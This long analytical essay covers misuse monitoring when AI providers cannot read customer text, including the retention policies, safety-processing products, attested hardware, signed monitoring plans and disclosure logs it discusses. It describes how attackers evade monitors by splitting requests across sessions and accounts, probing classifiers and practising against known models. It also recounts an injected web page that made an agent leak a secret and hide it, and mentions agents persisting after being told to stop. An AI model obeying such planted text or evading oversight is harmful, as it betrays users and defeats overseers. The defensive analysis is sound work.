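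The best compromise is probably for the provider to publish the code that decrypts prompts, sends signals and deletes text, but keep the classifier's weights secret, identified by a hash and checked by an auditor. The hospital could then verify for itself that no request can yield more than a five-bit signal, even if the classifier were malicious. It would need the auditor only to confirm what the classifier looks for. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the published code.

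The measurement or the commitment has to cover the settings too. Gloria Z describes an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which stressed that options set outside the measured software can undermine the whole guarantee. If the reporting threshold were such an option, the provider could lower it to zero and receive a signal about every letter without changing the measurement.

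The check also becomes less secret with use, because an attacker learns from each refusal that a certain wording fails. OpenAI's system reveals more because it shows customers the full alert, so the impostor can see which requests set off the check and under which category. But the provider also gets a signal each time, so the impostor cannot probe indefinitely without attracting attention.

### Correcting errors nobody at the provider can read

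Companies usually improve a classifier by collecting its mistakes, having people label them and training it again. Private inference prevents the provider from seeing those mistakes, and Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems. The provider has several substitutes for this process, but none is as good.

Most of the training can use text the provider is allowed to read, such as public data sets, prompts written by its own testers, and conversations from services with ordinary logging. This works as long as private traffic resembles that text. But hospitals and law firms are the customers most likely to choose private inference, and their documents are unlikely to appear in the traffic the provider can read. A classifier trained on few discharge letters might mistake a list of opioid doses for a question about drugs.

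Appeals can reveal this kind of mistake, but not attacks that the classifier missed, because an attacker who gets an answer has no reason to appeal. A classifier trained only on appeals would therefore become more and more lenient.

Random checks would rarely find missed attacks either. In the example, the classifier misses 5 harmful requests among about 10 million. If the larger private model reread a random 100,000 of the unflagged requests each day, it would find a missed attack about once every 20 days. Because it would report only totals, that attack would be indistinguishable from the model's many false alarms.

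The provider can learn much more by sending harmful requests itself. If its testers mix 1,000 such requests into the traffic and the check catches 950, the detection rate is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Because the provider wrote these requests, it can read them and see which ones got through. The result covers only the tricks the testers thought of.

Totals are often enough to detect a rise in false alarms. The program can run the old and new versions of a classifier side by side on the same private traffic and report only how often they disagree. If the new version flags 0.4% of requests where the old one flagged 0.1%, something has probably gone wrong, and the provider can go back to the old version before customers notice. The provider cannot see which letters caused the increase, but it can ask the hospital to check.

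Customers can also return a verdict without the text. For example, a nurse who reviews an alert could click "correct" or "mistaken", which sends a single bit. The provider should give more weight to a verdict from a hospital it has vetted thoroughly than to one from a three-week-old company.

Every correction changes the classifier and therefore its hash. If the hospital's software accepts only measurements on a fixed list, each correction stops the service until the hospital approves it. A careful hospital might take weeks, while a provider that discovers a new way around its checks would want to block it within hours. The provider can make quick fixes if the classifier is left off the fixed list and its hash only has to appear in a transparency log, but the hospital then learns about a new classifier after that classifier has started reading the letters.

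## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions

An honest customer might send any of the three requests, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss the impostor's plan, however quickly the provider corrects the classifier's mistakes. Real attackers divide their work too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an Anthropic threat report from September about an operation against roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

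### Adding up weak evidence

A monitoring program can catch an attack split across sessions by combining evidence that is too weak to act on separately. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attack involves three requests, each 20 times more common from attackers than from ordinary customers. If the requests are independent evidence, the program can multiply the three ratios.

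1. After the first request, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker rise from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000, or about 0.2%.
2. After the second, they are 400 to 10,000, or about 4%.
3. After the third, they are 8,000 to 10,000, or about 44%.

A program that forgets each request never gets past 0.2%.

This calculation overstates how well the program works, because the hospital's security team also sends all three requests in an ordinary week and would reach the same score. The program can tell the two apart only from the text of many sessions, which shows what the requests are about. The security team keeps asking about the hospital's own network, whereas the attackers in Anthropic's report targeted dozens of organisations.

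Sanchit Vir Gogia of the firm Greyhound Research told reporters that a system must retain some information over time to detect behaviour over time, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In the example, one running number per account would be enough, and nobody could reconstruct a discharge letter from it. But the number reflects only the classifier's original assessment. If the provider learns of a new attack technique next week, it cannot rescore last week's requests. The number also doesn't record whose network the customer was asking about. Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that their software needs the text itself, but in 2026 they disagreed over who should store it, who should hold the keys, and what the provider should learn.

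Detection also depends on how long the provider keeps records. If it keeps text for 30 days, an impostor who waits 31 days between steps never has two of them on file at once. A ten-step plan would then take more than nine months, a delay that would hinder a criminal but perhaps not a patient intelligence service. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but had not claimed that detection needs 30 days specifically.

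### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's data retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It covers Mythos-class models, which at the time meant Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to switch retention on before they could use the new models.

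Anthropic stored the text for customers who came to it directly, while Amazon's and Google's clouds stored it for customers who used Claude through them. The system deleted the text after 30 days unless automated checks had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for flagged content at two years. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and get a log of staff access. These were serious controls, but customers still relied mainly on Anthropic's promise about who would open the text and why.

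On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, customers had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share". InfoQ (2026) reports that they had access to the models for only three days before the export directive of 12 June ended it. InfoQ advised teams that had turned the setting on to restore zero retention with a central rule.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark and would have had to expose its private test questions, also declined. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026) lists three prominent critics: Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp, and David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Nadella's and Karp's companies sell software to the kind of customer the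 rule annoyed, so the two had a commercial interest in the issue.

Customers such as banks and law firms already monitor their staff and generally accepted that somebody should look for misuse. They objected to Anthropic storing their data, because they would then have to notify their own clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on sensitive material. They also wanted the reading done by their own employees whom they had cleared to read privileged documents.

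### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI saw an opportunity and on 19 August previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), presenting it as a way to keep offering ZDR on its best models. Rollout began in September, and OpenAI's API documentation now describes the product and refers customers to a technical white paper for details. For a hospital that keeps ZDR, the process works roughly as follows.

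1. The hospital sets up storage that it controls and meets some additional technical requirements.
2. OpenAI answers each request without keeping the text. The hospital's storage holds the record.
3. OpenAI's automated systems read related conversations together. OpenAI wants them to find people who probe its safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. They also look for AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.
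4. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity, and the hospital receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account. The hospital can investigate with its own records and may choose to send OpenAI some of them.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers on particular models, after telling them in writing. It has two fallback arrangements.

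Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores the text itself in encrypted logs. No person reviews it "unless required by applicable law", an exception that makes the guarantee weaker than it first appears. In August OpenAI had promised that customers would hold the keys to text on its machines, but if it couldn't open the logs, it would struggle to carry out a legal duty to review them. The exception may cover only suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for manual review under both Private Retention and ZDR, but a cautious hospital should ask whether it covers anything else.

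Safety Retention is stricter. OpenAI can impose it when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag. A hospital that has signed OpenAI's health-data agreement may still send patient records under either arrangement, so OpenAI's reviewers could read a flagged discharge letter without the hospital breaching its contract.

According to the DeepLearning.AI article, both companies' own software still has to decrypt the text to scan it. In a typical arrangement, the customer's key service decrypts data when approved software requests it, and the customer can withdraw the approval. This protects the hospital if a thief copies the stored files. It may also mean that a court has to seek the stored text from the hospital, though the article notes that neither company has addressed whether such logs could be obtained in a lawsuit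 against the provider. But holding the key does not let the hospital see what the approved software does with a letter after opening it.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. By then it had a strong commercial reason to give way. It makes most of its money from businesses, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes, and it listed its shares days before the beta opened. The 30-day rule survives, but EFS changes where enterprise customers' records are kept. The rule still applies in its original form to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models.

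If the hospital joins EFS, its software sends requests as before. Anthropic's systems then write an encrypted safety record to the hospital's cloud account and promptly delete their temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The hospital sets the access policy, holds the encryption keys and keeps the audit log.

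Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, explained the scans in a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard. Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. This separation is useful because Anthropic wrote the detector but doesn't run it on the letters. However, the hospital now relies on Amazon as well as Anthropic.

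When a scan finds something, it produces a "Safety Case". This gives the category of harm, the status of the case, and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The case contains no prompts or answers. The hospital's security team can feed it into the software it already uses to track alerts, and reports its findings to Anthropic, which also gets its own alert.

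Although the hospital owns the storage and the keys, its staff cannot read the safety records because Anthropic writes them in a protected format. This suggests a second layer of protection that the hospital's key does not remove. Anthropic probably has good reasons for it, since rivals would like to copy the model's reasoning and an attacker who could read the records would learn what the monitor sees. But a hospital that receives a list of transcript identifiers will need its own copy of those conversations, or a tool from Anthropic, to find out what happened. Gogia said of OpenAI's system that zero retention had only moved the burden of investigation, and the same is true here.

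EFS also has gaps in coverage. On Anthropic's own platform, it applies to the Messages API, the ordinary way for software to send Claude a prompt, but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. It does not yet cover Microsoft's cloud. Customers who attach their own key on the Claude Platform also get Access Transparency, and Anthropic says they can then no longer call the API directly from a web browser.

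According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock customers eligible for EFS have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. It does not share the retained text with model makers. But if the hospital lets Amazon route requests between regions, Amazon stores each letter in the region that processed it, which may matter a great deal to a European hospital.

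### What the privacy claims rest on

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | Anthropic EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, Amazon or Google | Customer's infrastructure | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer's cloud account, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | Provider; eligible customers can add their own | Customer | Customer, under the August plan | Customer |
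| What reads it | Automated systems, then approved reviewers if needed | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs on Bedrock and Google |
| What the provider's staff get | Flagged text, through a controlled path | Category and severity | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | Customer; OpenAI decides on sanctions | Customer; OpenAI decides on sanctions | Customer, who reports back |
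| Exceptions | Longer storage for flagged text or legal duties | Suspected child abuse images | The same images, and review required by law | Files, batches and managed agents fall outside |
| Who is left out | Consumer plans keep their own retention terms | Consumer plans and businesses without approval | Customers whom OpenAI has not moved to it | Non-enterprise subscribers; Microsoft's cloud for now |
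| Basis of the privacy claim | Promise, with an access log | Encryption in storage, promise during scans | Mostly a promise | Encryption in storage, promise during scans |

Neither company's announcement bases the claim on attested hardware. OpenAI has the stronger incentive to add it because it is also testing Private Inference, and much of the benefit of that would be lost if a monitor read a month of letters outside protected hardware. If the hospital's key service released the key only to a scanner with an approved measurement, the last row of the table could list "attestation" for the scans too.

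Neither announcement includes a detection rate. The testimonials in Anthropic's announcement come from large firms that helped design the system, and the private testers Abdullahi names were Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. This is good evidence that big companies find the arrangement acceptable, but no evidence that it catches attackers or that a small clinic could run it.

### When the alert goes to the attacker

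Alerts to the customer work well against a thief with a stolen login, and equally well when one of the hospital's own AI agents starts exploring databases it was never meant to access. The hospital's staff can read the conversations and cut off access within minutes.

The same alert warns the impostor, whose "security team" would report under EFS that the requests were an authorised test. Both companies get a signal of their own, so they do not depend entirely on that report. OpenAI uses its signal to decide on enforcement, and Anthropic can compare its alert with the customer's report.

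The provider must then decide what to do with little more than "cyberattack, severity 3" and its file on the customer. Identity checks are useful here because the same signal should lead to a telephone call if it comes from a hospital with a ten-year trading history, but might justify suspending cyber-related work for a month-old company until it explains the activity. Asking for the conversations won't settle the matter, since a criminal can refuse or send a forged testing contract, and an honest hospital may refuse because the conversations contain confidential letters.

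OpenAI could also move the impostor to Safety Retention and let its staff read flagged text. But it has promised written notice in advance, so the impostor would have time to leave before anyone read the text. The notice is fair to honest customers, and driving an attacker away has some value, though it produces no evidence for the police.

A provider could instead delay the customer's copy of an alert for new, lightly checked accounts. Honest new customers would then find out late if their password was stolen. A delay of a day or two in an account's first few months still seems reasonable, provided the contract discloses it.

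The impostor also controls the storage, and could delete a record or withdraw the key before a scan. Encryption can reveal tampering, but it can't restore a deleted file. The provider's best defence is to refuse further requests when a record it expects is missing or unreadable. This would occasionally cut off a hospital whose storage had failed, so the rule needs a grace period, during which an attacker could keep working.

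### Accounts held by different customers

In the original plan, the impostor sent the second request from another account. If the other two requests came from the first account, then with the same numbers as before, the first account reaches about 4% and the second 0.2%, compared with 44% if all three had come from a single account. Neither account is likely to set off an alert.

The scanner can read both accounts together if they belong to one customer, but if the impostor has registered two companies, each company has its own store and set of keys. Anthropic argued in September that detection requires correlating data across time and accounts, and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to find. Neither company specified in its announcement whether its scans compare accounts that belong to different customers.

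Under the original 30-day rule, Anthropic held the text of all its direct customers and could in principle compare it across them. Customer-held storage makes that harder, which is probably the largest loss of detection in the move to EFS. A provider can recover some of that detection in three ways.

The provider's cheapest option is to compare payment cards, network addresses and timing, which remain visible under every design in the table. Anthropic relied mainly on such information to connect the 24,000 accounts it accused Chinese companies of using. An attacker with two cards and two connections would get past this check, but it is hard to keep thousands of accounts separate. Limiting each person to one pseudonym would also link the impostor's two accounts without giving the provider a name.

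Another way to detect such misuse is for each scanner to send out a fingerprint of each suspicious prompt. If every scanner hashes prompts with the same secret key, identical prompts from different customers produce identical fingerprints. An attacker can defeat this by changing one word. Fingerprints that also match similar prompts are harder to evade, but they reveal more. For example, fingerprints from two law firms on opposite sides of an unannounced merger might match, and the provider would learn that the firms were working on the same thing.

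The most thorough option would use a single attested program. Each customer's key service would release its key only to that program, which would read the stores together inside protected hardware and output only a joint alert. This would catch the impostor's two companies. But the hospital would have to let the program read its letters alongside the files of thousands of other customers, so a single flaw could expose them all, and few hospitals would agree to that today.

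None of this helps if the impostor sends the second request to a different provider, since each company then has only half of the pattern. They could exchange signals about customers, as banks sometimes do, but they would need a shared identifier to know that they were referring to the same person.

### Counting without identifying anyone

Other tools study patterns across all users and report only aggregate results. The best known is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024 and ran on a million Claude conversations. A model summarises each conversation, a second program groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and analysts browse the rest.

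Clio revealed a network of accounts that checks on single requests had missed. The accounts used similarly structured prompts to write spam meant to manipulate search engines. Anthropic removed the network because the overall pattern broke its rules, although no single conversation did. To remove it, Anthropic had to trace the conversations back to their accounts, which a report containing only totals would not allow.

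Clio starts from conversations that Anthropic's systems can read, and its privacy depends on a model following its instructions and on the minimum group size. Neither gives a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google proposed *Urania*, a system that does a similar job but provides such a guarantee through differential privacy. A procedure is differentially private if its results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. In the basic version, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε is a number the designer chooses. A smaller ε means more privacy.

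The usual method is to add random noise to the count. Suppose 40 accounts ask about weaknesses in a remote-access product this week. With ε = 1, the program adds noise of typically about 1, so it might report 39 or 41. The analyst learns that interest is moderate but can't tell whether the impostor is among the 40. If 24,000 accounts ask, the noise makes no practical difference.

The same guarantee limits how well such a tool can detect the impostor. If an alarm based on these totals would sound 1% of the time without the impostor's account, then with ε = 1 it can sound at most about 2.7% of the time with that account. This limit follows from the definition of the guarantee, so it applies to any alarm based on the totals. If the guarantee protects each account separately and the impostor uses three, the limit rises to e^3 × 1%, or about 20%. Spreading an attack over more accounts therefore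 gradually makes it more visible to this kind of tool, but less visible to a monitor that scores accounts one by one.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025) describes how Google has combined this approach with protected hardware. The user's device encrypts data and sends it to a TEE, where a language model sorts it into categories and a program adds noise to the counts. Outsiders can check the software through attestation, and Google's analysts see only the noisy totals. This gives customers much better grounds for trust than a scanner whose behaviour they cannot check. A provider that saw questions about one remote-access product triple in a week could warn the product's maker and update its per-account monitor to look for the new technique, but it would not know which customers had asked.

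## Limiting what the checks look for and recording what leaves

A program that searches a hospital's letters for signs of a cyberattack could search them for mentions of abortion just as easily. If the program is a language model, the change might take one new sentence in its instructions. The provider could make this change in a software update, or a government could order it, and the hospital's doctors would notice nothing. Nobody would need to break the encryption or the hardware. The provider would still receive only a short signal, but that signal would now indicate an abortion instead of a cyberattack.

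### Scanning on users' devices

Security researchers raised this objection about client-side scanning, in which a phone checks messages or photos before encrypting them. Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that such scanning leaves the encryption intact but still lets someone search everybody's files without suspecting anyone in particular. They argued that only policy would keep a scanner for child abuse images from looking for other material that interests governments, and that a software update could extend it from photos to text or voice. Users could not check the list of banned images, because it has to stay secret.

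Apple had announced such a scanner two months earlier. Before a photo went to Apple's cloud storage, the iPhone would compare the photo's fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. Apple could open the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. A reviewer would then check them, and Apple would close the account and report the user.

Apple had anticipated the objection and planned safeguards. It would use only fingerprints that child protection groups in at least two countries had supplied, so no single government could secretly add a political image. It would publish a hash of the list, so users could confirm that every phone had the same one. It also promised to refuse governments that asked for more, but such a promise offers little protection in a country where refusing is a crime.

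Within two weeks, researchers extracted the fingerprinting program from existing iPhones and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child safety group, Apple's head of user privacy wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", which critics had argued.

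The comparison with private inference is imperfect. The hospital chooses to send its letters to a provider that already runs misuse checks, whereas Apple's scanner would have run on customers' own phones. Customers of an attested service can also detect changes to the software. But Apple's scanner could recognise only copies of known images, and extending it meant adding images to the list. A misuse check built on a language model is much easier to redirect, because the model can look for anything a person can describe.

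### Whether attestation helps against a government

Attestation lets a customer notice a change in the scanner, which seems to answer much of the objection, but Gloria Z explains in her essay why a government could get around it. She supports monitoring with trusted execution environments (TEEs) and counts the erosion of privacy under the guise of AI governance among "the worst failure modes".

The customer's software accepts a report because the chip maker's key certifies it. Anyone who controls that key, or can get another key certified with it, could produce a valid report for any measurement without owning the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so an American agency that wanted to read a foreign hospital's letters could in principle serve one secret order on the provider and another on the chip maker. Gloria Z considers relying only on chip makers from one country probably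 unacceptable, at least for checking an international treaty.

Relays and a public transparency log make it harder for a provider to run a special version of the software for one customer. But outsiders can inspect very little of how a chip is designed and made, and Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem. She notes that several projects now publish designs for security chips, though outsiders still can't see much of what happens in the factories.

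These weaknesses matter little to a hospital worried about curious staff at OpenAI, but a great deal to one worried about its own government or the provider's. Using trusted hardware against a machine's owner has precedent, since film distributors have long relied on it to stop customers copying films on their own computers.

### A plan that both sides sign

One answer to the objection is to let the customer veto changes. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (Penchas, Rinberg and G.Z., 2026), a short paper for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes that the provider and the customer both sign a description of what the monitor may look for. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) explains the protocol in more detail.

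1. The hospital and the provider agree on a plan and sign it. The plan specifies the inputs, every step of the computation, the model's instructions and the permitted output.
2. A TEE creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes the public one with its attestation report. The private key never leaves in readable form, and only the same software on the same chip can recover it after a restart.
3. The provider encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted copy.
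4. To run a check, the provider submits the plan, the encrypted conversations and its questions. A filter inside the TEE compares each question with the plan and rejects any that fall outside it.
5. An open model, which both sides can download and test beforehand, answers the permitted questions about the decrypted conversations.
6. A last filter releases only what the plan allows. It can be ordinary code, and a strict plan could limit it to a single yes or no.

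If a government told the provider to find letters that mention abortion, the provider would have to submit a question that the filter should reject, or ask the hospital to sign a new plan. The hospital could then refuse, call its lawyers or switch providers, whereas under an ordinary contract it might never find out about the search.

Rinberg's team has published a prototype that runs on rented protected machines. In its worked example, a company can ask what percentage of a user's chats concern work, and it receives only totals, with no group smaller than three. Rinberg gives no figures for accuracy, speed or cost. He says that anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, that a restart may erase the plans, and that nobody with a reason to break the system has tried yet. The prototype therefore shows little more than that the pieces can be connected.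 The requirement for an open model is another handicap, since the open classifier that Jin and colleagues tested missed nearly half of the unsafe texts.

### What a signature cannot prevent

In Rinberg's example, the filter in step 4 is itself a language model that judges ordinary sentences. If the plan allows checks for "preparation of cyberattacks", the filter might let through a question about people who recommend encrypted messaging to protesters. Narrow wording and examples of what the plan excludes would help, but both sides would need to test the filter on borderline questions before signing.

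Most customers' lack of bargaining power is a bigger difficulty. A provider could offer every customer the same plan and refuse service to anyone who declined it, and a government could order the provider to do so. A large bank might negotiate, but a clinic would sign, and the patients whose letters the model reads would have no say. Even so, a provider that has to ask thousands of customers to approve a search for abortions cannot keep the search secret.

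The protocol also doesn't protect conversations before step 3. The provider encrypts them itself, so it can read them first unless the model that wrote the answers also ran inside protected hardware. Signed plans therefore limit what a provider does with its archive, and private inference has to protect the text until it is encrypted.

Many answers together can reveal a lot, even if each one is limited. If every run releases one bit, 20 well-chosen questions can single out one record among about a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Totals can also reveal individual records. Suppose a plan lets the provider choose which letters to count. The provider asks how many of ten letters mention HIV and gets 4, then leaves one letter out and gets 3. Both totals meet a minimum group size of three, but the provider now knows that the omitted letter mentions HIV. A plan should therefore also fix how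 often the check runs and on which letters.

The protocol as Rinberg describes it would let a newly signed plan apply to old conversations, because the TEE can decrypt the whole archive. A customer pressured into signing a new plan would expose what its staff had already written. Designers could prevent this by attaching to each conversation the plan in force when it was written and having the TEE refuse to apply any other plan.

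Finally, the impostor who poses as a supplier of clinic software would also sign a plan, so they would know the monitor's instructions and could download the same model to practise evading it. Rinberg suggests that the plan list several interchangeable models and let the TEE choose one at random for each run. If the impostor's trick fools only one of five models, a single scan misses the attack one time in five. If the TEE scans the same conversation on ten days, the chance that it picks the fooled model every time is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But a trick that fools one model often fools similar ones, so the real benefit would be smaller.

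Rinberg also suggests that each side add a secret filter of its own to detect such tricks. That brings back some of the problem the plan was meant to solve, because the hospital's patient letters would pass through a program the hospital could not read. He would give the filter read-only access and let it output only a few bits.

### Recording every disclosure

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe CORDE, a system that records what leaves the protected environment instead of limiting it. Before anything derived from a user's text can leave, a log must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason. The researchers call this rule "confine or declare". The user can read the log.

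They had AI agents in mind as much as misuse checks. An agent that books a flight or searches the web has to send data to outside services, so a ban on sending any data out would make it useless.

CORDE works as follows.

1. Before sending a prompt, the hospital's software checks two measurements. One belongs to the service that runs the model, and the other to a separate TEE that keeps the log. It also checks which log the service will write to.
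2. The service wraps the prompt in a container labelled with the user's identity. Anything the program computes from the prompt, such as a summary or a search query, gets the same label.
3. When something has to leave, the service sends the log a declaration with the user, the content, the recipient and the reason.
4. The log stores the declaration, gives it the next number in that user's series and confirms.
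5. Only then does the service release the content, and only to the recipient in the declaration. Each declaration is good for one release.

To read the log later, the hospital's software sends it a fresh random number. The log signs a reply containing this number and the number of the hospital's latest declaration, say 14. The software then checks that it has received all 14 declarations with valid signatures. If the provider has removed the ninth, the software finds it missing. If the provider replays an old reply from when there were only eight, the random number in it doesn't match the one the software sent.

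A dishonest provider might keep two genuine logs, both of which would pass attestation, and write its disclosures to one while showing the hospital the other. CORDE prevents this by having each log create its own key pair when it starts and use the public key as its name. The hospital checks in step 1 that the service uses the log with that name, and accepts later replies only if that log has signed them.

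The same problem arises with saved conversations, because another machine might open them while the user is offline. The log therefore also holds the key to these conversations, and releases it only to a machine that has the expected measurement and writes to the same log.

### How CORDE performed

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses imitation versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent used a 32-billion-parameter open model running on an H100 GPU in confidential mode. It attempted the same 723 tasks with CORDE and in an otherwise identical protected system without declarations.

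| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Outside requests per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Time spent on declarations per task | None | 0.80 s |

CORDE increased the average time by 0.44%. The outside services kept their own record of the 13,402 requests they received, and every request matched a declaration, including the tool's name and the details sent to it. This is good evidence that the system records what it should in normal use. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, the service sent nothing.

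The percentage is small partly because the tasks were slow. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which is negligible in a task of two and a half minutes but would add more than 4% to a one-second answer. A misuse check that sent a signal for one request in a thousand would seldom add even that delay. The agent's poor success rate doesn't undermine the comparison, because both systems made the same requests and gave the same answers.

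One log running on three machines handled about 880 declarations a second. The researchers estimate that this rate would support about 7,300 such tasks at once. A provider could add more logs, since users need to see only their own declarations.

A program can leak text by accident, for instance by writing it to an error file. CORDE therefore uses a checker that examines the code handling private text, including the library code it calls. For 184 lines of this code, the checker examined 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes and found no leak. CORDE trusts vLLM, the program that runs the model, without checking it.

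### What the provider must be unwilling to do

CORDE's guarantee depends on Shiina and colleagues' assumption that a provider will read private data if it can do so unnoticed, but will avoid leaving evidence because users would stop trusting it. For example, a provider could declare an encrypted message that only it can read. The hospital would see an entry of meaningless characters, and the researchers assume that fear of questions about it would deter the provider.

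This is a reasonable description of a company that sells privacy to hospitals and banks, but it fits less well when a government orders the company to do something, since refusing may hurt the company more than losing customers would. It also assumes that customers read their logs. A doctor who gave an agent 20 such tasks a day would generate about 370 declarations a day, and 200 doctors would generate about 74,000. The hospital would need software to search them for patients' names or unfamiliar recipients, and that software could not easily spot a code hidden in ordinary-looking signals.

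CORDE also can't force the provider to keep the log available. If enough of the log's machines crash, the records become unreadable, and a hospital couldn't tell whether the crash was an accident or a cover-up. A declaration records that the provider received a signal, but not what it did with the signal.

Signed plans and CORDE cover different abuses, and a cautious service would use both.

| Abuse | Signed plan | CORDE |
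|---|---|---|
| Adding a new subject to the scan | Needs the customer's signature | Shows up as a new measurement, or as odd entries once signals leave |
| Stretching an agreed category | Depends on the filter's judgement | Customer may notice alerts on harmless letters |
| Sending out more than a signal | The output filter blocks it | Customer can read exactly what left |
| Sending many small signals | Only if the plan limits the number of runs | Customer can count them |
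| Passing a signal on to someone else | No protection | No protection |
| Forging an attestation report | No protection | No protection |

### Investigating an alert

If the misuse check reports the hospital's account to the provider as "cyberattack, severity 3," the hospital's staff can read the conversations and may find that the security team was testing its own network.

The provider cannot tell this from the signal. CORDE suggests a way for the provider to learn more without reading the text, and Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented incident. A user told an agent a secret reference number and asked it not to share the number. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the number to another address and not mention it. The agent obeyed, and its reply gave only the opening hours.

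The log contained the outgoing request, including the secret. The user reported the request to the provider with the number blacked out. The provider then started a second agent inside the TEE, which read the saved conversation and traced the leak to the instructions on the web page. The agent's report left out the secret, and the log recorded the report before the provider received it.

The same method could help the provider judge the hospital's alert, but it reveals far more than a signal. The provider limited the report to 150 words, which, at about 5,000 bits per 100 words, hold roughly as much information as 1,500 five-bit signals. Protecting the secret depended on a model following an instruction to leave it out. The demonstration also covered only one case, with invented data.

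A safer version would replace the free text with fixed questions. For a cyberattack alert, these might ask whether the requests name a network outside the customer's own, whether they concern more than one organisation, and whether the user mentioned stolen passwords. Ten yes-or-no answers reveal at most ten bits, and the customer could approve the questions in advance as part of a signed plan. The answers would distinguish the hospital's security team from most attackers, though an impostor who had read the questions would know which words to avoid.

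### Appeals

To contest an alert, the hospital has to know what it is accused of doing. A category and a severity are too vague, so it also needs to know at least which conversation set off the check. Rinberg proposes that the customer then prove, inside the TEE, that the alert was a mistake, without showing the provider any text. The customer could do this in two ways.

- Make a small correction that removes the alert. If a misspelled drug name looked like the name of an explosive, the customer corrects the spelling and the check runs again.
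- Ask another question, agreed with the provider, that shows the alert was wrong. For instance, it might establish that what looked like a public figure's name is the name of an internal product.

A dishonest customer could use appeals to learn which small changes get past the monitor. The TEE therefore records every appeal in a public log, where a long series of failed appeals would expose the customer. The log also includes a few words about each successful correction, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." But these summaries are public too, and five words chosen from a thousand common ones can carry about 50 bits of information, ten times as much as a safety signal. Choosing each summary from a fixed list of reasons would be safer.

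Rinberg argues that this process can settle "basically any dispute", because a customer has exonerating evidence exactly when the alert was wrong. That holds for misspellings but not for the hospital's security team, whose requests the classifier understood correctly. Their dispute is about whether the tester had permission, and the conversation may contain nothing about that. The impostor could add a forged contract to the conversation as easily as the hospital could add a real one.

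He also argues that a good appeals process lets providers make their checks more sensitive. This shifts the burden of errors to honest customers. In the earlier example of a provider with 10,000 false alerts a day, customers would spend 2,500 hours a day appealing them if each appeal took 15 minutes.

### Suspending an account

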